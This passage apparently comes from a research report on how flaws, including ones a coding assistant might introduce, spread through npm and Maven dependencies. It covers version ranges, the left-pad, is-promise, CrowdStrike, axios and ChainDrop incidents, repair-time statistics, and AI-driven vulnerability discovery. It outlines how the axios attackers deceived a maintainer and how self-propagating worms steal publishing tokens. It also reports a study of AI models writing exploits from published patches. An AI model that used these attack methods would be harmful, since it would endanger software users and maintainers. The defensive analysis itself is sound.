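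The 1.2% may be too high, because a path between two functions does not guarantee that a real input can trigger the flaw, or too low, because call graphs miss calls. *When Static Reachability Says No* describes a Python program in which the analysis marked 123 functions as unreachable, but 113 of them ran when the researchers used the program. Restoring four missing links made 50 of the 113 reachable, since one missed call hides everything beyond it. The researchers had picked programs on which two call graphs disagreed, so this result is likely worse than usual. The paper also cites a test of 31 Java programs in which call graphs had a median recall of 88% against what actually ran. Errors of that size could raise Mir and colleagues' figure considerably, but they seem unlikely to close a gap of nearly a hundredfold.

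Dependency maps can also miss faulty code. *Cross-Ecosystem Vulnerability Analysis for Python Applications* (2026) identified 39 Python packages that include their own copies of vulnerable libraries written in other languages, and whose Python code can reach the faulty function. PyPI's dependency lists omit those copies.

### Why the average misleads

In December 2021, programmers around the world were checking whether their systems contained Log4j, a Java logging package with a severe new vulnerability. Google (2021) counted 35,863 affected packages in Maven Central, over 8% of the registry. Google later reduced the count to about 17,000, or 4%, after learning from the CVE entry that only one of the two components listed there was faulty. Only about 7,000 of the packages in the original count depended on Log4j directly.

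For comparison, Google calculated that the average advisory for a Maven package affected 2% of the registry, and the median advisory less than 0.1%. In a registry of roughly 440,000 packages, that is nearly 9,000 packages for the average and fewer than 440 for the median. A planner who expected every flaw to affect 9,000 packages would overestimate the reach of most flaws by a factor of at least 20 and still underestimate Log4j's.

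Even the median probably overstates the reach of a typical flaw, because people look harder for vulnerabilities in packages that many others use. If flaws were instead spread at random across the npm packages of 2018, 96% of them would be in packages that reached fewer than ten others. About one in 580 would be in a package with at least the reach of event-stream. A sample of 1,000 random flaws would have an 82% chance of including at least one with that reach, but a sample of 100 would have only a 16% chance, so a small sample will usually make the problem look milder than it is.

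By the same figures, just 3.6% of packages accounted for at least 89% of the network's combined reach. The other 652,000 packages each reached fewer than ten others, so their combined reach was at most 5.9 million. The whole network's was at least 54 million, using the lower of Zimmermann and colleagues' two averages. If AI tools put flaws into the 3.6% half as often as into the rest, the average reach of an AI-made flaw would fall by almost half.

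### Is AI-written code in central packages or at the edge?

No study settles whether AI code is as common in the most-depended-on packages as in packages with few dependents. The closest comparison uses counts of signed commits. In March 2026, AI's share of commits was about the same behind the most-depended-on packages as across public GitHub. AI code is therefore clearly present in those packages and may be no rarer there than elsewhere. But much of GitHub consists of applications, coursework and experiments that nobody publishes as packages, so the GitHub-wide share does not show how common AI code is in packages with few dependents. Ten repositories also produced many of the signed commits behind the most-depended-on packages, so the reach of those few packages would matter more than the overall percentage.

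*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) has a much larger collection of 302,600 AI-attributed commits from 6,299 repositories. It reports how popular the repositories are, which is a weak substitute for the number of dependents. A popular application may have no dependents, while some small, little-known packages have thousands.

Wang and colleagues report that AI code is concentrated in tests, documentation and the routine code that connects other parts, while people still write most of the core logic. This finding is about where AI code appears within a project, and a central package also has tests and routine code. The finding also relies on their detector, which is unreliable.

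AI tools make it easy to publish new packages, but these start with no dependents, and most will probably never gain many. Widely used packages have long histories, and their maintainers may be more cautious about what they accept. But these packages also receive a steady flow of changes, and one flaw accepted there can affect more projects than thousands of flaws in packages with few dependents.

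Ul Haq and colleagues grouped 145,174 Maven packages by number of dependents and found slightly more vulnerabilities in the group with the most dependents than in the group with the fewest. Their count includes vulnerabilities inherited from dependencies, and people look harder for vulnerabilities in popular packages, so the finding does not show that maintainers of popular packages review code badly. But it is evidence against assuming that these packages are safer because more people watch them.

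## How quickly does a bad release reach downstream systems?

A bad release of a popular package can reach its first downstream system in less than 90 seconds. It takes much longer to reach most downstream systems, because many projects install new versions only when somebody refreshes a lockfile. Nearly all the timed evidence comes from incidents in which somebody withdrew or repaired the release within hours, so we know a fair amount about the first few hours of spread but much less about the following weeks.

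### How a release gets in

Suppose B's maintainer publishes version 1.4.3, with its slow date pattern, at nine in the morning. Which projects can receive it automatically depends on the version ranges that B's direct users have set. These are the usual ways to write such a rule in npm, according to *Dependency Update Strategies and Package Characteristics* (2023):

| Rule for B | Accepts 1.4.3 | Accepts 1.5.0 | Accepts 2.0.0 |
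|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4.2 (exact version) | no | no | no |
| ~1.4.2 | yes | no | no |
| ^1.4.2 | yes | yes | no |
| * | yes | yes | yes |

*Pinning Is Futile* (2025) explains that when a programmer adds a dependency, npm writes the version rule with a caret (^) by default. An npm project therefore accepts bug fixes and new features automatically unless its author opts out.

In a project with no lockfile, the morning could go like this:

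1. At 9:02 a programmer corrects a spelling mistake on a web page, and a server starts an automated build.
2. npm reads the project's requirements, finds package A, and reads A's rule for B.
3. npm asks the registry which versions of B exist and downloads 1.4.3, the newest one that fits.
4. The project's tests contain only ordinary dates, so they pass.
5. At 9:10 the server puts the new build into service.

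The project now has the flaw because somebody corrected a spelling mistake. A longer chain of dependencies would not have slowed this down. Even with five packages between the project and B, the only rule that mattered for 1.4.3 would be the one in the package that uses B directly.

That author can also delay a release for projects further down the chain. If A's author has pinned B to exactly 1.4.2, every project that gets B only through A stays on 1.4.2 until a new version of A comes out and any packages in between accept it. *A Large Scale Analysis of Semantic Versioning in NPM* (Pinckney, Cassano and colleagues, 2023) lists these intermediate packages among the main reasons why projects fall behind.

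A lockfile stops the 9:02 build from picking up 1.4.3, but an update bot can cut the delay this creates to almost nothing. *Putting the Semantics into Semantic Versioning* (2020) describes tools that plug into hosting services such as GitHub and propose each upgrade as a pull request. A programmer is supposed to check that the change is safe, and this work grows with the number of dependencies. Some teams let the bot accept an upgrade automatically when the tests pass, which would let the flaw in B through.

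Some installations never use a lockfile. A new project does not have one yet. The npx command, which downloads a tool and runs it immediately, does not use one either, because authors don't generally publish lockfiles with their packages.

Coding agents probably add to these fresh installations. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026) reports measurements by the security company Bloom Security at dozens of organisations. AI agents there installed about 70 packages a month on a typical computer and close to 350 on some programmers' machines, not counting their dependencies. These figures come from one company and may not hold elsewhere. If they are roughly right, agents give a new release many more chances to enter a system within hours.

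### How many projects take new versions automatically?

Pinckney and colleagues measured how quickly updates move through npm's version ranges. They collected data on every npm package up to October 2022, nearly 29 million versions of 2.7 million packages. They put a proxy server between npm and the registry to hide everything published after a chosen date, then ran npm's own installer at one simulated date after another to find the day each downstream package would first have received a given update.

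When developers used version numbers and ranges correctly, 90.09% of critical updates, such as security fixes, could reach downstream packages quickly. npm handles a release that adds a flaw the same way as one that fixes a flaw, so a bad release with the same kind of version number should spread about as easily.

The 90% is a share of updates, not of projects. The simulation also repeats fresh installations, so it leaves out the delay caused by an application's lockfile. Even under these favourable conditions, most packages had some out-of-date dependencies because they had so many dependencies and updates to track.

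The best figure for systems in use is indirect. In 2026, a malicious version of axios, a package that programs use to fetch data over the internet, was on npm for about three hours. Wiz's *Axios NPM Distribution Compromised in Supply Chain Attack* reports that axios was present in about 80% of cloud and code environments, and that Wiz saw the malicious code run in 3% of affected environments.

These two percentages are compatible because most npm packages permit the newest version of a dependency, but only a small fraction of systems install a new version in any given three hours. Wiz's percentage is a share of environments, each of which may contain many projects, so the share of individual projects that installed the release was probably lower than 3%.

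### Three accidents

Accidents are the closest analogue to an error by a coding assistant, since nobody intended harm or tried to speed up the spread. The best-known accident involved a missing package rather than a faulty one. On 22 March 2016, after a dispute over a package name, the programmer Azer Koçulu removed 273 packages from npm. Thousands of projects depended on one of them, left-pad, mostly without their developers knowing.

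According to npm, its registry began recording hundreds of failed installations a minute shortly after 21:30 UTC. Within ten minutes, another programmer published an identical replacement for left-pad, but had to give it a new version number, 1.0.0. Many projects got left-pad through a package called line-numbers, which required exactly version 0.0.3, so their builds kept failing. npm restored 0.0.3 from a backup at 23:55, about two and a half hours after the failures began.

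The missing package affected new builds at once because each one tried to download it from the registry. Programs already running still had their copies. The line-numbers package required an exact version of the missing package, which would have protected its users from a bad release but also blocked the replacement.

The is-promise incident is more like what would happen with B. The package contains a few lines that check whether a value is a "promise", JavaScript's term for a result that will arrive later. On 25 April 2020 its maintainer, Forbes Lindesay, published version 2.2.0 with settings meant to support a newer way of loading code. One of the mistakes was writing a file's location as "index.js" when newer versions of Node.js, the program that runs JavaScript outside the browser, required "./index.js".

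Qi, in *What Really Happened with the is-promise NPM Incident?*, gives the times from Lindesay's own summary:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 15:03 | Lindesay publishes 2.2.0 |
| 17:16 | Another programmer proposes a repair |
| 17:48 | Lindesay learns of the problem through social media |
| 17:54 | Lindesay publishes 2.2.1, which still breaks some programs |
| 18:08 | Lindesay publishes 2.2.2, which works |
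| 19:20 | Lindesay withdraws 2.2.0 and 2.2.1 |

Lindesay published a working version twenty minutes after hearing about the problem. Most of the three hours had passed before Lindesay heard about it, and no other maintainer could publish a fix. Lindesay had also released 2.2.0 from a personal computer without running the project's automatic tests, which did not check the package in the form users would install.

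The is-promise package had about 12 million downloads a week, and GitHub listed 3.5 million projects that depended on it. But Snyk's *Why did is-promise happen and what can we learn from it* (2020) found that the release had not broken thousands of existing builds. It mostly affected people who were starting new projects with tools such as Facebook's create-react-app, many of whom ran those tools through npx. The damage was also limited because only recent versions of Node.js rejected the release's settings.

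The spread of this mistake depended on shared version rules. Node.js's documentation classes such a change as breaking, which calls for a new first number. Lindesay raised only the middle number, so ordinary caret ranges allowed the release. Snyk, a security company, calls this an innocent mistake and not a supply-chain problem because the registry had nothing to fix, which is fair as a judgement of npm alone.

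The file that caused the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 did not pass through a package registry. CrowdStrike sells security software, called a sensor, that runs on customers' computers and receives frequent data files describing new threats. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) dates the release of the faulty file to 04:09 UTC on 19 July. The file made the sensor try to read memory outside the permitted area, which crashed Windows. CrowdStrike withdrew the file at 05:27, 78 minutes after releasing it.

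Microsoft, in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024), estimated that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the total. That is an average of about 109,000 a minute. npm has nothing comparable, because it sends packages to projects only on request, while CrowdStrike sent its file to every suitable computer that was online.

CrowdStrike's customers could not have avoided the outage by updating cautiously, because the company let them stay one or two versions behind on the sensor but not on the data files. It tested new sensors in stages, first on its own machines and then with early adopters, but did not promise staged releases for data files until after the outage. An automatic checker had passed the faulty file because of a bug in the checker.

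Recovery took much longer than the spread. Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it, but many that had crashed needed repair by hand. By the evening of 29 July, ten days after the release, about 99% of the sensors were online again, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024).

### The axios attack

Attackers want their releases to spread, so malicious releases are a better guide to the maximum speed than to the normal speed. In September 2025, attackers took over the npm account behind chalk and debug, two small packages that many JavaScript projects install. The attack on axios six months later left a much more detailed record.

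The attackers spent about two weeks deceiving the lead maintainer of axios, using an invented company, a convincing chat workspace and a video meeting at which the maintainer installed what looked like a missing update. The fake update gave them control of the maintainer's computer and npm account. They put the malicious code in a new dependency, plain-crypto-js, rather than in axios itself. The dependency's install script downloaded a program for remotely controlling the computer installing it.

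Huntress, a security company that monitors its customers' computers, recorded what followed. All times are UTC, and the release of axios came on 31 March 2026:

- At 23:59 on the previous evening, the attackers published the malicious version of plain-crypto-js.
- At 00:05 an automatic scanner run by the company Socket flagged it as malware.
- At 00:21:58 the attackers published axios 1.14.1.
- At 00:23:27 a Mac belonging to a Huntress customer ran the malware, 89 seconds after the release.
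- At 00:58 Huntress saw the first infection of a Windows computer.
- At 01:00 the attackers published a second malicious version, 0.30.4, for projects that still used the older line of axios.

Socket's scanner identified the harmful component 16 minutes before axios began to deliver it. Sophos' *axios npm package compromised to deploy malware* reports the first sign of the compromise among Sophos customers at about 00:45 and widespread impact by 01:00.

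People also noticed the bad release quickly, but removing it took longer. According to the maintainer's post-mortem, reproduced in *Re: Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026), users reported the compromise at around 01:00, and the attackers used the stolen account to delete the reports. At 01:38 another project member warned the public and contacted npm directly. The maintainer gives 03:15 as the time npm removed the malicious versions, while Tafani-Dereeper (2026) puts the end of the attack at 03:25 and Huntress at about 03:30.

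Huntress saw at least 135 computers contact the attackers' server. It found the malicious dependency deep inside other packages, including a WordPress tool, so some victims probably never chose to use axios. Huntress considers the first infection typical of projects with caret ranges and no lockfile. SANS, a security training organisation, concluded that organisations were safe if a lockfile held axios at an earlier version or if they had turned off install scripts.

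The time of day may have affected these numbers. The attackers published just after midnight UTC, when maintainers in Europe were likely to be asleep and fewer European programmers would have been running builds. A release at midday might have reached more systems in its first hour, but people might also have removed it sooner.

### Worms

A worm is malware that spreads without further help from its author. The Shai-Hulud family, which first appeared on npm in September 2025, does this by stealing passwords and access tokens. When somebody installs an infected package, the worm searches the computer for credentials that can publish to npm. It then adds itself to every package those credentials control and publishes the infected versions. Anyone who installs one of them may start the process again.

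In November 2025, Shai-Hulud 2.0 infected 796 packages that together had more than 20 million weekly downloads, according to a Datadog count cited in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). A later version, Mini Shai-Hulud, had spread to more than 170 npm packages by mid-May 2026, as Trent (2026) reports in *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine*. Its makers then released the source code for others to use.

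ChainDrop, a worm descended from Shai-Hulud 2.0, began on 4 August 2026 in the GitHub account of the maintainer of keyv and cacheable, packages that programs use to store data temporarily. The first malicious change appeared at 09:02 UTC. Six minutes later, according to Datadog Security Labs' *'ChainDrop' worm compromises hundreds of popular npm packages* (2026), somebody using the same account posted a warning not to publish anything until the project had investigated. The project's own release system published keyv 6.0.0 with the worm inside at 09:35.

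*ChainDrop npm Worm* (Likhith, 2026) reports that a package from a different publisher carried the worm by 09:38. The first public alarm came at 10:17, npm started removing packages at 10:39, and keyv was back at its previous safe version by about 11:15. The worm kept spreading during the clean-up, and by 13:20 it had infected 433 packages beyond the original eleven, an average of nearly two a minute.

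The average doesn't show how unevenly the worm spread. Four groups of packages, each under one organisation's name, account for 335 of the 433. A stolen token that can publish 141 packages lets the worm infect all of them at once. The pace therefore depended heavily on how many packages each stolen credential could publish, and much less on how quickly ordinary projects adopt new versions.

The worm did use version ranges, however. When it used a stolen npm token to infect a package, it raised only the last part of the version number, as a bug fix would, and both caret and tilde rules accept such a release. It also relied on install scripts. npm had begun to block these by default only a month earlier, so the worm presumably ran mainly on machines with older versions of npm or with settings that still allowed scripts.

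Counts of the infected packages disagree:

| Count | Packages | Versions |
|---|---|---|
| StepSecurity, where Likhith works | 444 | 2,212 |
| Aikido | 868 | 1,381 |
| SafeDep, all suspected | 353 | 442 |
| SafeDep, verified | 79 | 353 |

The researchers quoted in TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* counted 1,381 versions of 868 packages, so the widely repeated figure of 1,300 packages in its headline is wrong. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore, in *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages* (2026), correctly gives 1,300 as a number of versions. Aikido counted more packages than StepSecurity but fewer versions, so each must have recorded some that the other missed. When The Hacker News published *Keyv-Linked npm Worm Poisons Hundreds of Packages* (2026), nobody could reproduce the larger totals from a complete public list.

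Attacks of this kind have continued on a smaller scale. On 28 August 2026, Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* reported that attackers had published ten malicious versions of a code-generating package. On 8 October a related worm appeared in the npm package of Tensorlake, a platform for running AI agents. The package had about 12,000 weekly downloads, and Trent reports that researchers flagged the worm within minutes. The worm skipped most automated build servers, which are one of the fastest ways into downstream systems, and targeted programmers' own machines instead.

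### The incidents side by side

| Incident | Release or removal (UTC) | First known detection | Withdrawal or repair | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| left-pad, 22 March 2016 | about 21:30 | within minutes | 23:55 | hundreds of failed installations a minute |
| is-promise, 25 April 2020 | 15:03 | by 17:16 | repair 18:08, withdrawal 19:20 | no count; mostly new projects |
| CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024 | 04:09 | before 05:27 | 05:27 | 8.5 million computers |
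| axios, 31 March 2026 | 00:21 | about 01:00 | 03:15 to 03:30 | 135 computers seen by Huntress; 3% of affected environments seen by Wiz |
| ChainDrop, 4 August 2026 | 09:35 | 10:17 for the public alarm | from 10:39, over many hours | at least 444 packages infected; 10 environments seen by Unit 42 |

The last column mixes several kinds of count, so it can't be used to rank the incidents. The CrowdStrike figure is an estimate of all the computers the update affected. The axios figures come from companies that see only their own customers. ChainDrop's 444 packages were sources of infection, and the number of computers that installed them is unknown.

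### Downloads and affected systems

Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, detected ChainDrop running in ten environments. The true number must be higher, because Unit 42 cannot see everyone's systems. But nothing suggests that it was anywhere near keyv's 154 million weekly downloads, the kind of figure that reports of such incidents usually lead with.

One reason for the gap is that download counts include every version of a package. The infected keyv was version 6.0.0, and the previous safe release was 5.6.0. A project that specified keyv ^5.6.0 could not have received 6.0.0 unless someone decided to upgrade. The attackers had changed the project's release settings so that npm would offer 6.0.0 as the latest version, which put new installations at risk. But most of the 154 million downloads probably came from projects that already used an older major version.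 The infected versions of flat-cache and file-entry-cache were more dangerous in this respect, because they looked like bug fixes to versions already in use.

Download totals also include the same users many times. A server that runs fifty builds a day may download a package fifty times. Copies kept on a company's own network lower the total, since one download can supply many computers. These copies can also keep a bad version in circulation after it has been withdrawn, and Qi believes this prolonged the is-promise incident.

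What download figures can give is a rough idea of the wait before the first installation. If a package has D downloads a week, spread evenly, and a share q of them take the newest version, the average wait is

wait = 168 / (D × q) hours.

Axios has 100 million downloads a week, so even if only one in a hundred took the newest version, the wait for the first download of a bad release would be well under a second. Huntress's 89 seconds is therefore the time until the first infection among its own customers, and others were very likely infected sooner. For a package with 100 downloads a week, a tenth of them of the newest version, the wait would be about 17 hours, so speeds measured on the most popular packages do not apply to a typical one.

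### How a coding error would differ

The flaw in B would get into fresh builds as quickly as malware in an equally popular package. The is-promise release suggests that people starting new projects and people running tools directly from the registry would receive it first. Established applications with lockfiles would mostly receive it later.

People noticed the bad is-promise release because it crashed programs, and the malicious axios release partly because companies scan new releases for suspicious behaviour. A flaw that followed the slow pattern in B would neither crash programs nor behave suspiciously. Robinson and colleagues found that the median npm vulnerability became public about 71 months after the first release that contained it, roughly 17,000 times as long as the malicious axios release was available. A silent flaw can keep reaching new projects throughout that time, so the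 number it eventually reaches may depend little on how far it spreads in the first three hours.

The axios release would probably have taken longer than four days to reach every environment, the time implied by a constant rate of 3% every three hours. Projects that build most often and have no lockfile run a bad release in the first hours. The remaining projects update more slowly, and some may never take that version.

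An error in B also cannot publish itself in other packages, so the hundreds of packages ChainDrop infected are a poor guide to how far an ordinary error would spread.

A single installation of the malicious axios was enough to compromise an unprotected machine, but many systems could install B's version 1.4.3 on its first day without any failing.

Attackers also choose their targets, and they picked axios because it is popular. They released versions for both its current and older lines to reach as many projects as possible. A coding assistant's mistake can occur in any package and any kind of release. Pinckney and colleagues found that releases with new features or breaking changes appear more likely than bug-fix releases to introduce vulnerabilities. npm's default caret rule accepts new features but not breaking changes, so some of these flaws would reach projects within minutes and others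 only when somebody decides to upgrade.

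## How long does a flaw last before it is found and fixed downstream?

In one study, known vulnerabilities in npm packages typically lasted about five years before anyone released a fix. Downstream projects then took months more to adopt it. The five-year estimate is probably too high for the flaws studied, but the study leaves out undiscovered flaws. AI systems now report thousands of vulnerabilities, several times faster than maintainers fix them.

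### Flaws still open when a study ends

A study of repair times has to end on some date, when some flaws will still be unrepaired. If a flaw has lasted twelve months by then, the researchers know only that its total lifetime will be at least that long. Leaving such flaws out would make repairs look quicker than they are. With survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live, they can count the twelve months without guessing the rest.

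Its standard tool is the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which gives the share of flaws S(t) still unrepaired after time t:

S(t) = the product of (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ) over every repair time tᵢ up to t.

Here dᵢ is the number of flaws repaired at time tᵢ, and nᵢ is the number still unrepaired and under observation just before it. Take five invented flaws:

| Flaw | Months observed | Outcome | Under observation just before | Share unrepaired afterwards |
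|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | repaired | 5 | 4/5 = 80% |
| 2 | 10 | repaired | 4 | 80% × 3/4 = 60% |
| 3 | 12 | unrepaired when the study ends | 3 | 60% |
| 4 | 24 | repaired | 2 | 60% × 1/2 = 30% |
| 5 | 40 | repaired | 1 | 0% |

Flaw 3 appeared only twelve months before the study ended. It counts as unrepaired at 2 and 10 months, then drops out of the calculation without lowering the curve. The curve first reaches 50% or less at 24 months, which is the median. Excluding flaw 3 would give a median of 17 months for the other four, and treating it as repaired on the study's last day would give a median of 12 months for all five.

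### The npm medians

Robinson and colleagues used this method on the vulnerabilities in their npm sample, measuring from when the first affected version appeared on npm. Half of the vulnerabilities had a fix within about 59 months, a year less than the 71 months it took for half to become public. Severity made little difference, although critical vulnerabilities took about four months longer than the rest to become public.

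About 83% of the flaws had a fix before publication, nearly 10% got one afterwards, and 7% had none. The median fix came 19 days before publication. This is consistent with medians twelve months apart, because the difference between two medians need not equal the median difference.

Maintainers often knew about a flaw well before the public did. Some entries also reached the databases in bulk. The study notes a jump in June 2018, apparently because HackerOne, which runs vulnerability-reporting programmes, added many entries within three weeks. If those entries described old fixes, they would lengthen the time to publication and raise the share of flaws fixed before publication.

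Both medians also depend on the first affected release, which an advisory can place too early. Suppose the advisory for B's slow date pattern listed "all versions before 1.4.4" because nobody had worked out where the flaw began. The flaw lasted 116 days, from the bad release to the repair, but if B had first appeared on npm five years before the bad release, the flaw would seem to have lasted more than five years. In their main analysis, Robinson and colleagues do not test how often this happens. The error would inflate both medians but not the 83% or the 19 days, which depend only on the repair and publication dates.

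A study by Iannone and colleagues, summarised by Przymus and colleagues, gives some idea of the possible inflation. It traced 3,663 vulnerabilities in 1,096 GitHub projects to the commits that introduced them, and at least half lasted 511 days, or about 17 months. The tracing relies on Git's blame function, which tends to date flaws too late and so understate how long they last. The two samples differ, but 17 to 59 months seems a reasonable guess for a typical lifetime.

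Ul Haq and colleagues report that repairs in Maven Central came an average of about 1,700 days after the first affected release, close to npm's 59 months. They also report that most repairs came within about 150 days. Both figures can be true only if the slower repairs took around nine years on average, so at least one is doubtful.

The npm figures are biased the other way because they leave out undiscovered flaws. Every vulnerability in the sample was already public, so the estimator has no unfinished cases to adjust for in the publication curve. Including undiscovered flaws would lengthen the median, but the size of the increase can't be estimated from the advisories.

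### How a repair moves downstream

Chinthanet and colleagues followed vulnerability fixes in npm packages up to August 2020. They examined 231 fixes by hand and found that the median fix changed 10 lines, while the median release containing one changed 219. In 92% of these releases, no more than one commit in seven was related to the vulnerability. Maintainers sometimes hold a finished fix until the next planned release. For example, the maintainers of socket.io, a networking package, accepted a fix on 27 April 2012 and released it 89 days later, on 25 July.

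About 65% of the repairs came out as bug-fix releases, 28% as feature releases and 7% as breaking releases, which npm's default version range excludes. Even when the repair was a bug-fix release, only 21% of the packages that directly used the affected package could adopt it with a small update from their current version. Another 59% moved to a new feature or breaking line to get the repair, and 20% stopped using the affected package. When the repair came in a breaking release, 54% stopped using it.

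The researchers also measured the delay at each step along the dependency chain:

| Steps from the repaired package | Median delay, repair on the newest line | Median delay, repair on an older line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 164 days | 89 days |
| 2 | 157 days | 139 days |
| 3 | 130 days | 101 days |
| 4 or more | 112 days | 96 days |

Each row gives the delay at that step alone, so a repair that must pass through three packages could easily take more than a year. High-severity repairs moved fastest, with a median of 91 days at the first step, compared with 194 days for medium severity and 123 for low.

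These delays probably overstate how long new installations stayed exposed. Chinthanet and colleagues counted a package as vulnerable if the lowest dependency version it accepted was vulnerable. A package that required dependency B at "^1.4.2" would count, even though a new installation would use the fixed version, 1.4.4. This helps explain why Pinckney and colleagues found that most critical npm updates could reach downstream packages quickly.

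Przymus and colleagues have newer figures for Maven Central, up to August 2024. The median time to a repaired release was 65 days for the vulnerable package itself, 140 days for packages one step down the dependency chain, 676 days at five steps and 1,822 days at ten. Yet at every step after the original package, the median time between the last vulnerable release and the next clean one was only about 40 days. Przymus and colleagues conclude that short delays accumulate along the chain.

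That seems to explain less than half of the delay. The average delays at the individual steps add up to 915 days over the whole chain, while the average total delay at ten steps is 2,075 days. The sum is rough because each step involves a different set of packages, but the gap suggests that something else also slows long chains, such as a larger share of neglected packages.

The Maven researchers counted from when a CVE entry became public and removed cases in which the repair came earlier. Together with a filter for misordered versions, this removed 37% of the projects. The 65 days therefore cover only maintainers who had not already fixed the flaw, and can't be compared with npm's 59 months. Yang-Smith (2025), in *Tracing Vulnerabilities in Maven*, also studied repairs made after publication and found that maintainers took 78 days to fix critical vulnerabilities and 151 days to fix low-severity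 ones. Severity makes a clear difference once people know about a flaw. This is compatible with its small effect in Robinson and colleagues' figures, where most of the time passes before anyone knows.

### Log4Shell

Log4Shell, the Log4j vulnerability of December 2021, shows how far downstream a fix may have to spread. According to CBS News, a researcher at the Chinese company Alibaba had reported the flaw in late November to the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains Log4j.

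corbet (2021), in *Understanding the Impact of Apache Log4j Vulnerability (Google)*, quotes Google's finding that Log4j was more than one level down in over 80% of the affected packages. In a majority it was five levels down, and in some as many as nine. Java packages usually name one version of each dependency, not a range, so the repair had to move up one level at a time:

1. Apache released a repaired version of Log4j.
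2. The maintainer of a package that used Log4j changed the version number and published a new release.
3. The maintainer of the next package adopted that release and published another.
4. After the last package in the chain had done the same, the owner of the application rebuilt it and put it into service.

An inactive maintainer at any level can delay the fix for everyone who depends on that package. The application's owner can avoid the wait by forcing the build to use the new Log4j, but must first find out that the application contains Log4j. The Record reported that waiting for other maintainers could add weeks or months. Google's researchers expected a full clean-up to take years, since maintainers had updated only about 48% of the packages affected by earlier Java vulnerabilities. In 2022 a US government review board predicted that unpatched copies would remain in use for a decade or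 longer, according to The Record's *First Cyber Safety Review Board report*.

The prediction looks sound so far. Sonatype's *Exploring Unnecessary Risk* (2025) reports that programmers downloaded Log4j from Maven Central nearly 300 million times in 2025, and that about 13% of those downloads still contained Log4Shell. Among the ten countries with the most developers, the share ranged from 8% to 29%. ITPro's *What is the Log4Shell vulnerability?* cites a similar figure from the security company Contrast Security, which found vulnerable Log4j versions in 12% of the running Java applications it monitored in late 2024.

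The two figures measure different things and may agree partly by chance. Download counts include busy build servers many times over and miss applications that nobody has rebuilt since 2021. Sonatype also sells tools for finding vulnerable packages. Even so, a shortage of fixes is probably not the main problem, because a safer version existed for about 95% of the vulnerable components downloaded.

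### AI-driven discovery

In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, in which about 50 partner organisations search their own software for vulnerabilities with an AI model called Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in the first month, and that several found bugs over ten times faster than before. Independent reviewers checked most of a sample of 1,752 open-source findings that the model had rated high or critical. About 91% were real, and 62% deserved a high or critical rating.

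Repairs have not kept up. Openwall (2026) reproduces the May figures from Anthropic's public dashboard, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for November:

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to open-source maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be repaired | 97 | 629 |
| Share repaired | 6% | 12% |
| Not known to be repaired | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between the two dates, Anthropic sent maintainers about 150 reports a week, and they fixed about 23 a week. Although the share fixed doubled, the backlog tripled.

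The backlog may include reports that are wrong and flaws that have already been fixed. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the November reports without an independent check, though outside reviewers confirmed 94% of the findings they examined. Some maintainers also release fixes without announcing them, and Anthropic may miss these. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company removed duplicates before the November count, so the weekly number of new reports is slightly too low.

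Anthropic reported in May that a serious bug took two weeks on average to repair. By then, maintainers had repaired only 75 of the 530 serious bugs reported to them. If the average covers only those 75, it omits the bugs still unrepaired, which is the same mistake as leaving flaw 3 out of the example. Even if all 629 repairs made by November were for the 1,596 reports sent by May, they would cover only 39% of those reports, so the median repair time for bugs of all severities is very probably more than five months.

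Several maintainers told Anthropic that they were severely short of time, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly. They were already dealing with many poor AI-generated bug reports. Organisations that fix their own code do better. Mozilla, for example, found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing the model. Patches are also taking longer to install in the organisations covered by Verizon's annual security report, where the median time to patch grew by 11 days in a year, according to Tenable (2026).

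Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) objected in June that almost none of the vulnerabilities had patches and that Anthropic would not release details. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, added that the public list of findings still had only its first 1,611 entries. Both criticisms are somewhat weaker now, since the list had 7,349 entries by November and Anthropic publishes details once a disclosure deadline passes. Most of the published cases are in large, long-established programs and libraries such as Wireshark and LibreOffice, so we can learn little from them about how flaws are found in small packages like B.

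A wave of discoveries in old code will also distort measurements like Robinson and colleagues'. If an AI model finds a fifteen-year-old flaw, the flaw has been found sooner than it otherwise would have been, but it still adds a fifteen-year case to the record. The median age at publication could therefore rise for a while even as discovery speeds up.

### From repair to attack

A published repair shows attackers where the flaw was. In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) tested how quickly Anthropic's models could use this information. They gave the models 18 security repairs to Firefox's JavaScript engine. Mythos Preview produced a working exploit for eight of them, the first in just under an hour. Mozilla would not release the version containing that repair for another 18 days. Given 21 Windows repairs without the source code, the model produced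 eight exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, at about $2,000 each.

The researchers attacked the Firefox engine in isolation from the rest of the browser, and the Windows exploits required an account on the machine. A real attack also involves finding targets and avoiding detection. But the result means slow repairs are riskier than before. When experts needed several weeks to write an exploit, updating within a month was often soon enough. The socket.io repair was in public source code for 89 days before its release, long enough for a model to write an exploit many times over.

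Records of real attacks show a smaller change. Garrity, at the security company VulnCheck, found that the median time from a CVE's publication to its known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. About 200 were exploited within 31 days, much as in the two previous years, while the number of new CVEs rose by 45% on the previous six months. With more new CVEs, a larger share of the vulnerabilities available to attack are recent, which could lower the median even if attackers worked no faster.

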